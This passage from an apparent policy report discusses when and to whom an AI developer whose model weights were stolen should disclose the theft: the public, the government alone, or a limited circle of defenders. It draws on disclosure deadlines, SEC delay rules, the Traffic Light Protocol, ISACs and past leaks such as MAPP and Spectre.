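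Coordinated disclosure with a deadline removed that option, because the researcher would publish whether or not the company was ready. Microsoft proposed a 30-day deadline in 2001. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws, later adopted 90 days, or seven if attackers were already using the flaw. Schneier (2008) argued in *Boston Court's Meddling With "Full Disclosure" Is Unwelcome* that companies act because of the threat of publication, even when researchers give them advance notice.

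### Where the comparison fails

Coordinated disclosure gives a company a private period to fix a software flaw. After a model is stolen, the developer can close the hole the thief used, but it can't recall the copy. Waiting beyond the first week or two would protect few people, and the developer would still have no fix to offer when it disclosed the theft. If software practice is any guide to timing, the closest match is probably the seven-day limit for flaws already being exploited, since someone already has the model.

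As an exception, Schneier opposed publishing flaws in critical systems, such as air traffic control, if the systems were hard to fix and an attack would cause serious harm. Opponents of publicity could cite this exception, but news of a theft would not show attackers where to strike, as publishing such a flaw would. The exception is a better argument for keeping the thief's method secret, especially if other developers have the same weakness.

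A more serious difference is that outsiders may be unable to set the developer a deadline. A researcher who finds a software flaw can publish it if the company stalls, but the developer and the thief may be the only ones who know about a theft of weights. The law would have to set the deadline, and enforcing it might depend on employees willing to speak out. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend whistleblower protections and public information sharing because outsiders know too little about AI companies, including their security practices.

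### What an ordinary person could do with the news

The main objection to public notice, which is largely right, is that most people couldn't act on it. Someone who hears that a thief has a powerful hacking model can install updates, turn on two-step login and distrust unexpected requests for money, but these steps are sensible anyway. If the model can help build a biological weapon, a household can do almost nothing. An alarming announcement with no practical advice might just frighten people or lead them to ignore the next one.

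Small organisations could make more use of a public warning. A dental practice or a small town's water company may not belong to an ISAC (an industry group that shares threat information), so the news may be the only way to reach it. It would need to know what kinds of attack to expect and what to do first, but not how to carry them out, just as, in Culp's comparison, someone can take an aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache.

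Ordinary people can also use news of a theft to hold a developer to account. Customers can leave, and voters can press for stricter rules. After the September reports about OpenAI's agents, a Democratic politician promised hearings if the party won the House, and the New York legislator Alex Bores asked whether the affair proved the need for mandatory reporting, according to Fortune (2026). Such promises may not improve security, but legislators can't hold hearings on a theft they don't know about.

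To judge a developer, the public would need different information than defenders need. Arnold and Llerena list questions about the Hugging Face break-in that would also apply to a theft of weights: how long the company took to notice, whether earlier incidents should have alerted it, and how quickly it told those affected. They also warn that under voluntary disclosure, companies that come forward face more scrutiny than those that stay quiet. Requiring every developer to disclose would avoid this.

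The case for telling defenders immediately is stronger than the case for telling the public immediately. A warning has to arrive quickly to protect anyone, but most of that protection comes from reaching defenders, including small ones. Accountability requires publicity, but a hearing held three months after a theft can be as thorough as one held after three days.

Supporters of immediate publicity can reply that a developer may keep postponing a promised announcement. A fixed legal deadline would largely prevent this. They can also say that a warning sent to thousands of hospitals and water companies would soon leak. This second point is harder to answer, so anyone who wants to warn small organisations quickly should probably plan for the public to find out at about the same time.

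## The case for telling the government alone

Some people worry that a warning to thousands of hospitals would soon leak and reach the thief. They would have the developer report the theft confidentially and let officials decide whether anyone else should know. The American state laws and the EU rules already work roughly like this once they apply.

The main reasons for secrecy come from police and intelligence work, and most of them hold only for a while.

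### What a warning could spoil

Suppose American intelligence learns of a theft from an informant inside the foreign agency that carried it out, and the developer has noticed nothing. If the developer then announces the theft, the agency will wonder how the developer found out and may look for the informant. The Department of Justice (2023) recognises this danger in its guidelines on when hacked companies may delay telling investors, and considers the risk higher if the company knows of the intrusion only because the government alerted it. This reason for silence can last for years if the informant stays in place. It is much weaker if the developer could plausibly have spotted the copying in its own logs.

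Secrecy also lets investigators keep watching the thief. If he thinks nobody has noticed the theft, he may go on using the same rented servers, and investigators may be able to see who buys copies from him and whom he plans to attack. What they learn could make a later warning far more useful. This reason for secrecy no longer applies if investigators lose track of him, and it becomes hard to defend once they see him preparing an attack, because they then know whom to warn.

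The best reason to tell only the government is probably that the police might recover the weights. A few days after the theft, the thief may still have them on a single drive. If the police seize that drive before he makes another copy, they have undone the theft, which no warning can do. An announcement might prompt him to hide or sell a copy.

A made-up example shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose the stolen model would cause $100 million of damage a month for ten months, until open-weight models catch up, and that a warning would let defenders prevent a fifth of the damage. Staying silent for a month while the police prepare a raid then costs $20 million. If the raid gets every copy, it prevents the remaining nine months of damage, which would total $720 million even if defenders were warned after the first month. Silence is therefore worthwhile if it improves the raid's chances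 by about three percentage points. If open-weight models will catch up in three months, a successful raid saves only $160 million, so silence has to improve its chances by 12.5 points. If the thief has already passed the weights on, the police may still arrest him, but that won't stop others from using the model.

A notice might also confirm to a thief or a buyer that the files are genuine. Most thieves could check this themselves by running the model and comparing its answers with those of the developer's public service. But a thief may have only some of the weights, or an unreleased model that he can't compare with anything. A buyer is more likely to be unsure, because a stranger on a criminal forum who claims to be selling a famous model may well be lying, and a statement from the developer would support the seller's claim. This reason for telling only the government no longer applies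 once whoever has the files gets the model running.

None of these reasons applies once the thief publishes the weights. The police can no longer seize the only copy, anyone can test whether the model is real, and the developer can say it learned of the theft from the internet, even if it found out another way.

### How long the law lets a company stay quiet

The Attorney General can postpone a listed company's deadline for telling investors about a material cyber incident if disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay can last up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can extend it by up to 30 more on the same grounds. In extraordinary circumstances the Attorney General can add a final 60 days, but only for national security. After 120 days, the SEC must approve any further delay.

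The Department of Justice's power to approve delays is narrower than it looks, because it depends on whether the disclosure would be dangerous, not whether the hack was. The department expects that companies can usually describe an incident safely in general terms. It would consider a delay if, for example, the thief had used a flaw that nobody could yet fix or the government was about to make an arrest. It can also approve a delay for only part of the information, so a company might have to disclose when a theft happened but not what the thief took.

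The FBI also won't process a company's request to delay disclosure unless the company submits it immediately after deciding that it must disclose, according to the National Law Review. If the Attorney General ends a delay early, the company has four business days to file, as Mondaq's *Corp Fin issues new CDIs on delaying Form 8-Ks* explains.

The delay permits the company to postpone its filing, but the company could still warn a cloud provider privately during that time. An agency that wants a delay is also supposed to get the company's agreement.

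The closest example is F5, whose equipment manages traffic on many large networks. On 9 August 2025 the company discovered that hackers working for a foreign state had broken in. The hackers stole some source code and details of flaws that F5 was still working on. The Justice Department approved a delay in public disclosure on 12 September, according to F5 (2025), and CyberScoop attributed the delay to law-enforcement considerations. F5 went public on 15 October, 67 days after the discovery. American and British agencies then issued alerts, and a senior US official warned of potentially "catastrophic" compromises, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Warns of ‘Catastrophic’ Hacks After Cyber Firm F5 Breach* (2025).

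Internet scans found more than 260,000 exposed F5 systems, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2025). For 67 days, the public didn't know that a hostile state had details of unfixed flaws in F5's products. But F5 could at least offer its customers a security update in October, which covered 44 newly catalogued flaws. A developer whose weights were stolen would have no such update to offer, so it would need a better reason to delay telling the public, such as an arrest.

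State data breach laws are looser about timing. They require companies to notify people whose personal information has leaked, but commonly allow a delay if the police think a notice would impede a criminal investigation. California's law sets no maximum for this delay and requires the company to notify people promptly once the police decide that doing so would no longer compromise the investigation. Model weights aren't personal information, so these laws would matter only if the thief also took something like customer records.

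### How the government decides whether to reveal a software flaw

American agencies sometimes discover software flaws that the maker doesn't know about. They can tell the maker, who can then fix the flaw for everyone, or keep it secret and use it to break into adversaries' systems. They decide through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which considers the interests ("equities") of different agencies. Healey and Daniel (2026) recount in *After the Flood* that the National Security Agency's own hackers considered some flaws so dangerous that they wanted to tell the makers.

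Under the White House's 2017 charter, an agency that discovers a security flaw submits it to a secretariat at the NSA, which circulates it to the other agencies. The agencies argue for disclosing the flaw or keeping it secret, and a board of their representatives decides if they can't agree. The charter favours disclosure in most cases, and every year the board reconsiders the flaws it has kept secret.

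A weight theft would probably never enter this process, because a stolen model isn't a software flaw. The flaw the thief used might qualify if the government had found it and the software's maker didn't know about it. The board could then tell the maker, and other AI developers using the same software would get a fix without hearing about the theft.

If an agency submitted the theft anyway, the board would have to weigh the value of watching the thief against the value of warning defenders. When the government keeps a software flaw secret, it can hope that no adversary will find it, although thieves can steal the tool that exploits it, as they did with the NSA's EternalBlue. With stolen weights, an adversary already has the model, so the case for disclosure would be stronger in that respect. But disclosure would also help defenders less, because no fix would follow.

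The board would then have to decide whom to tell. The process is designed to inform the software's maker, but the developer of a stolen model may already have reported the theft. The board has no ready list of hospitals or DNA-synthesis companies to warn. Its yearly review would also come too late if open-weight models caught up with the stolen model within five months.

Still, reviewing old decisions seems to matter. The *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), says agencies disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, ten of them after reconsidering decisions from earlier years. The public can't judge the whole process, because the number of flaws that agencies kept is classified. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* adds that some flaws escape review, and that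 ODNI had published figures for only one year, though it was supposed to have produced them going back to 2018. Similar problems could easily arise with weight thefts if officials decided in secret and published a yearly count.

### The duty to warn people in danger

Intelligence Community Directive 191, which James Clapper signed in July 2015 as Director of National Intelligence, deals with warnings more directly. ODNI's *Duty to Warn*, the text of the directive, requires intelligence agencies to warn people of impending threats to kill, seriously injure or kidnap them. It covers foreigners as well as Americans, and threats to institutions and places of business as well as individuals. A stolen model would have to pass several tests:

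1. **An intelligence agency must have the information.** An NSA intercept would count. A developer's report to a state office in California wouldn't, unless somebody passed it on to an intelligence agency.
2. **The threat must be to life or limb.** Copying weights doesn't hurt anyone by itself. In emptywheel's *How does duty to warn extend to cyberattacks* (2015), the blogger suggested that a serious hack might count as a threat of bodily harm. This seems reasonable for an attack on a hospital's ventilators, but less so for a ransom demand that happens to delay surgery, because the directive is about intentional violence.
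3. **The information must be "credible and specific", and the threat impending.** A theft with no known target would almost certainly fail here.
4. **No waiver may apply.** An agency can stay silent if a warning would "unduly endanger" its sources, methods or operations, if the victim already knows, or if there is no reasonable way to warn the victim. One senior officer confirms that the information is good enough for a meaningful warning, and a different one decides on the waiver. If there is doubt about whether a threat meets the threshold, the agency should warn unless it has grounds for a waiver.
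5. **The agency must find a safe way to deliver the warning.** Where possible it writes a "tear line", an unclassified passage that leaves out anything that would identify the source. It can also deliver the warning anonymously if nothing else would protect its sources or operations.

Suppose the NSA intercepts messages in which thieves plan to use a stolen model to shut down the ventilators at a particular British hospital next week. The directive would require a warning unless an officer waived it. If the messages show only that the thieves have the model and are interested in European hospitals, it probably wouldn't require one. Even in the first case, the agency could warn the hospital of an attack on its ventilators without mentioning the stolen model, so other hospitals would learn nothing.

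The directive gives victims no right they could enforce in court. But the tear line weakens the case for silence, because it sometimes lets the government warn a victim without exposing the source. It would work less well if so few people knew of a theft that any mention of it would identify the informant.

### What officials might do with the secret

Officials who receive a confidential report might wait too long to act. In July 2021 a criminal group called REvil attacked between 800 and 1,500 businesses through the software company Kaseya, locking their files. The victims included schools and hospitals. The FBI reportedly obtained a key that could have unlocked the files but withheld it for nearly three weeks, according to a letter from the House Oversight Committee (2021) asking the bureau to explain the delay. The Hill's *FBI withheld decryption key for Kaseya ransomware attack for three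 weeks* reports that the bureau was planning an operation against the group, but the group's websites went offline before the operation could begin.

The FBI apparently kept the decryption key for eight days after REvil went offline. Tech Newsday's *FBI Withheld REvil Decryption Key, Victims Left Panicking* (2021) dates the shutdown to 13 July and the release of the key to 21 July. The FBI's director, Christopher Wray, told Congress that agencies made such decisions "as a group, not unilaterally". A government assessment had found the harm less severe than officials first feared, according to the Washington Post report summarised in Schneier on Security's *FBI Had the REvil Decryption Key*. The comparison with stolen weights is imperfect, because a warning can't undo the damage as the key could. But the case suggests that officials with a good reason to wait may keep waiting after the reason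 has gone.

Officials may also lack the staff to do much else. CISA, the agency that would probably have to warn hospitals and water companies, has lost a third of its workforce and faces a proposed $500 million budget cut, according to Federal News Network's *The AI arms race everyone's ignoring* (2026). The article, an opinion piece from the security company Xint, argues for more government action on software flaws.

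Even a well-staffed agency might not know whom to warn. 林 reports that one of Fireworks AI's cloud suppliers had a security incident on 23 October 2026, and that hackers exploited it to break into a Fireworks machine the next day. An agency that heard about the first incident would have had about a day to work out that Fireworks was at risk. Fireworks reported its own break-ins to both law enforcement and its customers, so a company can involve the police and still tell others.

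The government has a new channel to some of the people it might need to warn about a theft. Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse, helps agencies, AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure coordinate repairs to software flaws found by AI. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run it, and participation is voluntary, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. Officials could perhaps use the same contacts after a theft, though the clearinghouse handles software flaws, not stolen models. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts consider the government's promises about it overblown but think it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

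Supporters of confidential reporting can reply that only the government knows about both the theft and any operation against the thief. A developer that announces the theft could wreck an operation it doesn't know about, such as NSA surveillance of the thief's email or a planned police raid.

This is a good argument for telling the government first, but a weaker one for telling only the government. Officials rely on what their own agencies find out and what others tell them, and a developer may not have to tell them anything. They also can't normally see who is renting chips from a cloud provider. To find out whether someone is running the stolen model there, they would probably have to ask the provider and tell it at least something about the theft.

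### Secrecy with an expiry date

A law could let officials keep a theft secret for a fixed period, after which the developer would have to warn defenders unless someone approved an extension. The SEC rule has this basic design, but its periods are too long for stolen weights. If open-weight models catch up with a stolen model three months after the theft, a 30-day delay uses up a third of the time in which a warning could help, and a 120-day delay uses up all of it. An initial period of 14 days, renewable once, would probably be better.

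The period should start when the developer has good reason to believe a copy has left its control. Under the SEC rule, the period starts later, when the company decides that an incident is material, which is one reason companies can disclose incidents months after discovering them. To get the initial 14 days, an investigator would have to state in writing what a warning would spoil, such as a particular raid or source. An official outside the investigation would decide on any extension, much as Directive 191 separates the officer who confirms a threat from the one who can waive the warning.

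The secrecy should also end early if the reason for it disappears. If the police carry out the raid or the thief publishes the weights, the developer could have a day or two to send the warning. If investigators see an attack coming that could kill people, they should warn the target at once, with a tear line if necessary. The developer and the agency could write the general warning on the first day so that it is ready when the secrecy period ends.

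The hardest case is the informant who stays in place for years, since a short delay would not protect him. Officials could sometimes wait until the developer could plausibly have found the theft on its own, for example through an audit of its logs. Otherwise they would have to persuade the outside official at each renewal that the informant was still worth more than the warning.

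## The case for warning a limited circle

An official who can't yet announce a theft may still be able to tell the people who could do the most about it. A cloud provider could look for a customer running the stolen model, and a maker of hospital software could release its fixes sooner. Neither would need to know about an informant or a planned raid. Supporters of this middle course would send a limited-circle notice to chosen defenders within days and tell everyone else later.

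The main argument for warning a limited circle is that some defenders can help far more than others. A handful of companies rent out most of the world's cloud computing, so warning them could cover many of the places where a criminal might run a very large model. A restricted notice can also include details that a public one should leave out, such as the size of the model's files, because they might help a buyer check that a copy is genuine. Private warnings have worked before. DNA-synthesis companies patched their screening software after researchers privately showed them that AI-redesigned toxins could evade it.

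The obvious worries are that somebody in the circle will talk and that somebody outside it will need the warning.

### The labels that limit sharing

Security teams already mark warnings with the Traffic Light Protocol. The current version, from FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, has four labels and a stricter form of one of them:

| Label | Whom a recipient may tell | Possible use after a weight theft |
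|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Nobody beyond the individuals who received it | A call to one cloud provider about a suspicious customer |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | Colleagues who need to know | Technical details for cloud providers and rival developers |
| TLP:AMBER | Colleagues and clients who need to know | Defensive advice to hospitals and their contractors |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels | General advice to everyone in a sector |
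| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | A public notice |

A recipient who wants to share more widely than the label allows must ask the sender. The labels have no legal force of their own, so someone who ignores one may lose access to future warnings but hasn't necessarily broken a law or contract. The labels don't expire unless the sender adds a date.

A warning's sharing label can determine whether the warning is useful. In May 2026 WaterISAC, the water industry's information-sharing centre, put TLP:AMBER+STRICT on a report about possible Iranian retaliation for American strikes. Under that label, a small utility couldn't pass the report to an outside contractor that ran its control systems. WaterISAC also listed the report's title on its website. That did little harm, but the title of a warning about stolen model weights could by itself reveal the theft.

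### How a warning travels through an ISAC

Most ISACs serve one industry. A member that spots an attack sends a report to the centre, often through a private website, and can usually ask the staff to hide its name. Analysts check the report, compare it with others, remove details that would identify the victim and agree on a label with the sender. They then email the warning to members or post it on a members' site. They may also send technical clues, such as server addresses, in a form that security software can read. Members reply with what they have seen, and the analysts update the warning.

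After a theft of weights, the developer could send one notice to a coordinator, who would pass it to the ISACs for health, finance, water and other sectors. Each ISAC would add advice for its own members. The weakness is that most automated systems for sharing threat data would have nothing to distribute at first, because there is no server address to share until somebody finds out where the stolen model is running. Until then, a person at each member organization, such as a hospital, would have to read the warning and decide what to do.

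In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from certain lawsuits when they share "cyber threat indicators" under its rules. The act's definition of these indicators includes a description of information that an intruder has taken, so a notice that someone has copied a model's weights would probably qualify. But the act was due to expire in December 2026, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that the administration's plans for AI threats rely heavily on the voluntary cooperation this law makes possible.

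### Briefings for people with clearances

If the government knows of the theft only from an informant, even a TLP:RED notice may be too risky. Officials can instead brief company staff who hold security clearances. The Department of Homeland Security sponsors clearances for some people who work in critical infrastructure. These people go through a background check, sign an agreement that makes disclosure a potential crime, and hear the information in a secure room, with their phones left outside.

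The government can also give people temporary security clearances. Reuters reported in May 2013 that the FBI had done this for scores of bank executives after months of attacks on online banking. The executives went to more than 40 FBI offices to join a classified video conference about who was responsible.

A security chief who receives a classified briefing can't tell her staff why she wants them to work all weekend, and she may not even be able to tell the chief executive why she needs the money. So a classified briefing works best when it comes with an unclassified instruction, such as "disconnect these systems by Friday". Classified briefings would suit a few cloud providers much better than thousands of hospitals, many of which have nobody with a security clearance.

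### The AI-ISAC that nobody has opened

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI standards centre and the White House cyber office to set up an AI-ISAC to share AI security threats, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said the plan for the AI-ISAC was still "a pre-decisional memo" and that he knew of no launch date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). No launch appears to have been made public by late November.

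Part of the delay comes from a reasonable question about whether anyone needs a new centre. Andersen said the government didn't want to duplicate what companies already had. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, by the technology industry's own centre, IT-ISAC, makes a similar point. Both are probably at least partly right about weight theft. Hospitals already have an ISAC, and a new one made up of AI companies wouldn't reach them. But somebody still needs to take the developer's report and send it to all the existing centres.

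It is also unclear who in government would do this. CISA was to help build the AI-ISAC, but the White House has left the agency out of public discussions of its new AI task force (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). The task force is supposed to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and critical infrastructure. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, wants the government to declare AI a critical-infrastructure sector and put CISA in charge of its cybersecurity. The designation would give developers access to tailored threat intelligence, but a former homeland security official predicted a turf war over who would lead (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*).

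Several other channels exist or are on the drawing board:

- A playbook from CISA (2025) describes how companies, agencies and foreign partners can voluntarily share information about AI security incidents.
- More than 120 technology organisations have proposed an exchange called SAFE, with confidential reports of AI incidents and "timely notification to any affected organizations", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. A hospital that a thief might attack next month may not count as affected.
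- The leading developers have the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but its members are developers, not hospitals.
- Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues for a government "fusion center" for AI threats, meaning an office that pools intelligence from different sources.

Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws that AI finds, is the closest thing to a working coordinator. It checks reports of flaws, removes duplicates and sends the rest to software makers through a platform at Carnegie Mellon University, according to Mondaq. Gold Eagle would need a different procedure for a stolen model. The White House has also declined to say which companies take part (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*), so outsiders can't tell which defenders Gold Eagle would reach.

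### Adapting a plan for dangerous capabilities

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a warning system for a related problem, when somebody discovers that a model can do something dangerous, such as break into power stations. The proposal draws on interviews with 66 experts. The "finder" would tell a central coordinator, preferably in the US government. The coordinator would judge how serious the report is and send it to "defenders", such as agencies, cloud providers or DNA-synthesis companies.

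In the main example, a developer discovers partway through training that its model has become much better at hacking. The coordinator alerts CISA, which confirms the finding, and agencies then use the model to find and fix flaws in critical infrastructure. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model but achieves little with it.

The plan relies on attackers not knowing about the ability, or not having a model with it. O'Brien and colleagues list theft of model weights as one way for attackers to get access. After a theft, then, the defenders have lost much of the head start that the plan is meant to give them, and would have to do the same things faster:

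1. **Finding.** The developer would usually be the finder, but a cloud provider or an intelligence agency might notice first. Any of them should be able to report to the coordinator.
2. **Reporting.** The developer sends a short notice within a day or so, without waiting to work out who did it. O'Brien and colleagues want deadlines for reports on capabilities, and theft gives the developer even less time to spare.
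3. **Judging the danger.** The developer has usually tested the model already, so the coordinator can start from those results. If the developer had reported the model's dangerous abilities when it found them, the coordinator would have the results on file before the theft.
4. **Choosing recipients.** For a hacking model, the coordinator tells cloud providers, software makers and the relevant ISACs. For one that could help make a pathogen, it tells the health department and DNA-synthesis companies.
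5. **Using the original.** The developer still has its copy, and can let software makers use it to look for the flaws that the thief's copy would find. This may be the most useful step, because it gives defenders something to fix.
6. **Widening the circle.** On a fixed date the coordinator sends the warning to everyone in the affected sectors and then to the public.

O'Brien and colleagues found that companies were reluctant to tell the government about model capabilities, partly because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A company that had just lost its most valuable secret would have more reason to worry. The coordinator should therefore ask for very little information. It can decide whether to warn hospitals without the weights, the security logs or the names of suspects.

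### What the warning could say

The coordinator should assume that the thief will eventually read the notice. A version for hospitals might go like this:

> **TLP:AMBER.** You may share this with colleagues and clients who need it to protect themselves. You may tell staff to do the work below without explaining why. An unauthorised party has a copy of an AI model that can find and exploit flaws in widely used software with little human help, and has probably had it since the third quarter of this year. The developer's tests found no comparable danger in biology. We are highly confident that the copy exists and moderately confident that its holder can run it. We know of no attack that has used it. Within three days, install outstanding updates on all systems that face the internet, and require a second proof of identity for remote access. Within a week, put a recent backup offline and check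 that you can restore from it. Within a month, separate medical devices from office networks. The sharing restriction ends at noon UTC on 14 December. We may extend it once, by 14 days.

The notice gives a quarter of the year instead of a date because the thief might use the exact date to work out which log exposed him. It leaves out the developer's name, which a hospital doesn't need. It gives separate confidence levels for whether the copy exists and whether the thief can use it, so readers know which part might turn out to be wrong.

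Cloud providers would need a different version, under TLP:AMBER+STRICT, with details that would not help a hospital. They would want to know roughly how much memory the model takes up, how many chips it needs and what its traffic looks like.

One drawback is that few companies have a model that fits the description, so readers would guess which company it was. They might pick the wrong one, which would then have to deny a theft it knew nothing about. If that began to happen, the coordinator would probably have to name the right developer early.

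### Microsoft's early-warning programme

Since 2008 Microsoft has told selected security companies about flaws in its products shortly before it publishes the fixes, so that their software can recognise attacks on the day the fixes come out. These companies belong to the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) and sign an agreement not to disclose what they learn.

In March 2012 Microsoft fixed a serious flaw in Remote Desktop, a Windows feature for controlling a computer from a distance. Within days, code for exploiting it appeared on a Chinese website. Luigi Auriemma, the researcher who had found the flaw, recognised part of the code as work he had submitted privately. That May, Microsoft expelled Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese member of its programme for giving security firms early warning of flaws, after concluding that the company had broken its non-disclosure agreement.

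More harm followed the suspected leak in 2025, but nobody has proved that the leak happened. Microsoft published fixes for flaws in SharePoint, its document-sharing software, on 8 July. It later said that attackers had tried to use the flaws as early as 7 July. Dustin Childs of Trend Micro, a security company that belongs to MAPP, told The Register that members had received notices on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. The fixes were also incomplete, and attackers broke into hundreds of servers. Microsoft blamed three groups based in China.

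Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating whether the attackers had learned of the flaws through MAPP. The timing is suspicious, but a researcher had demonstrated an attack on SharePoint at a hacking competition in May, and the attackers could have found the flaws independently. Microsoft doesn't appear to have published a finding. In August it stopped sending sample attack code to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, including China. Those members now get a written description when the fix comes out.

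Microsoft had to send the members of its circle enough detail to recognise an attack, and that detail could also help them carry one out. A notice that model weights have been stolen needn't contain anything so dangerous. A leak could still ruin a police raid, but a coordinator can probably safely warn a larger circle than Microsoft did.

It could borrow two precautions, though. It could send less to recipients who might have to pass the notice to a hostile government, and it could change a few harmless words in each copy so that a leaked text would show who had leaked it.

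### Who heard about Spectre and Meltdown

Spectre and Meltdown are flaws in how computer processors save time by guessing which instructions come next. A malicious program can exploit them to read passwords and other secrets from memory. Google researchers reported the first of them to the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. The companies told the makers of major operating systems and some large customers about the flaws, and agreed to disclose them publicly on 9 January 2018.

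The secret lasted seven months, even though many engineers had to work on the defenses. It came out six days early, largely because outsiders noticed Linux developers hurriedly making odd changes and guessed why. Hospitals' defensive work after a weight theft would be less likely to reveal the secret, because they install updates all the time. A cloud provider would be easier to notice if it suddenly began questioning customers who rented a certain number of chips.

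The bigger problem was who had been left out. Intel told members of Congress that it hadn't informed the US government before the news broke, and American cyber officials found out from press reports. The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had told some Chinese customers, including Lenovo and Alibaba, before it told the US government. Smaller cloud companies also learned from the news, and some set up a shared chat to work out what to do. Developers of OpenBSD, a free operating system known for its security, complained that nobody had told them.

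The chipmakers chose to warn people who could write fixes and customers who mattered to them. That was understandable, but the small cloud companies' customers were just as exposed. The developer of a stolen model would also be tempted to call its biggest customers first, which is a good reason to have someone else choose the recipients. O'Brien and colleagues want a coordinator that isn't beholden to any one party. That coordinator should draw up the lists before any theft occurs.

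### How large a circle should be

Suppose each recipient independently has a chance *p* of leaking the warning in the first month. The chance that at least one of *n* recipients leaks it is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in a thousand, that chance is about 5% for a circle of 50, about 63% for a circle of 1,000, and more than 99% for a circle of 5,000.

If each recipient independently has a probability *p* of leaking, adding one more to a circle of *n* raises the chance of a leak by *p*(1 − *p*)^*n*, which gets smaller as the circle grows. When *p* is 0.1%, the first recipient adds 0.1 percentage points, the 1,001st adds about 0.04 points, and the 5,001st adds almost nothing. Once a leak is likely anyway, there is little reason to leave anyone out.

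The figure for *p* is invented, and real leaks aren't independent, since one person carelessly talking to a journalist can lead to several more leaks. But a medium-sized circle is probably still the worst choice, because it carries most of the risk of a leak and leaves thousands of defenders unwarned. It would be better to first tell perhaps 50 organisations, chosen for what they can do about the theft, and then everyone else.

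### Small organisations and allies

Small organisations would often be in the second group, if anyone warned them at all. Many American local governments have fewer than five people working on security, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026). They used to get warnings through MS-ISAC, a federally funded centre for state and local governments, but StateScoop's *CISA ending MS-ISAC support* reported in September 2025 that CISA was withdrawing its support. Large companies can set up such centres themselves. In May 2026 eight American telecoms companies founded a new ISAC, with their own security chiefs as its first board, according to ExecutiveBiz's *AT&T, Seven Others Establish C2 ISAC Cyber Group* (2026).

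Warning a limited circle can still help small organisations indirectly. If the company that makes a clinic's record system fixes a flaw, the clinic gets the update without having heard of the theft. The executive order behind Gold Eagle also directs officials to make AI security tools easier to get for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). But only the clinic can take its backup offline, so the clinic would eventually need the warning itself.

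Allied governments are a harder case because O'Brien and colleagues designed their system for the United States and left other countries' reporting systems aside. An American coordinator could reasonably include the British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand cyber agencies from the start, since Washington already shares intelligence with all four. Each agency could then warn its own country's hospitals on the same date. Traffic Light labels would make this easier, because security teams in many countries use them and recipients don't need a clearance. If the coordinator waited for the American public notice before telling allies, British hospitals would needlessly get the warning weeks after American ones.

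### Trading on the warning

News that a listed company's best model had been stolen could sharply lower its share price, so everyone in the circle could profit by trading before the news got out. The Spectre and Meltdown chip flaws raised the same problem, because many people knew of them before the public did. In November 2017, months after Intel learned of the flaws, its chief executive, Brian Krzanich, sold company stock that press reports valued at $24 million. Intel said the sale was unrelated and followed a prearranged plan, and no regulator appears to have accused him of wrongdoing, but the timing caused a scandal.

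American law forbids trading on important confidential information when doing so breaks a duty to its source. A Traffic Light label alone may not create that duty, so the coordinator should make recipients agree in advance not to trade on its warnings, and should keep a list of who received each one and when. Banks need particular care because their security teams need the warnings but their traders must not get them.

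A listed developer that warns people directly must also follow Regulation FD, which restricts companies from telling investors and market professionals important news before the public. The rule exempts disclosures to people who expressly agree to keep the information confidential, so the same agreement would also deal with most of this problem. A hospital technician who was warned could still bet against the developer's shares, but investigators would have a list of names to start from.

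## Whether cyber defenders and cloud providers act on warnings

The arguments for warning hospitals, software makers and cloud providers all depend on whether they would act usefully on a warning. No known theft of frontier weights can test this, but hackers have stolen attack tools and security secrets before, and researchers have measured how people respond when told that their systems are vulnerable.

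### The theft of FireEye's tools

FireEye, an American security company, had a team that attacked customers' networks to show them their weak points. On 8 December 2020 the company announced that state-sponsored hackers had stolen the team's software. FireEye (2020) also published hundreds of countermeasures that day, mainly rules that let security programs recognise the tools, and a list of software flaws to fix. It had already given the countermeasures to partners, including the Department of Homeland Security, which built them into their own products. CISA's *Theft of FireEye Red Team Tools* (2020), an alert issued the same day, directed security staff to the countermeasures.

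At that point neither FireEye nor CISA knew of anyone using the stolen tools. The warning may be only a small part of the reason, though. The tools relied on well-known methods and contained no exploits for unknown flaws, many were already public, and FireEye didn't expect the theft to help the thief much.

An AI developer could copy only part of this response. Security software can look for a stolen program because the file is the same each time someone uses it, but a stolen model can write new code for every attack. The developer could still run its own copy of the model against common software and list the known flaws that the model exploits most reliably, so that hospitals would know which updates to install first.

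### EternalBlue and WannaCry

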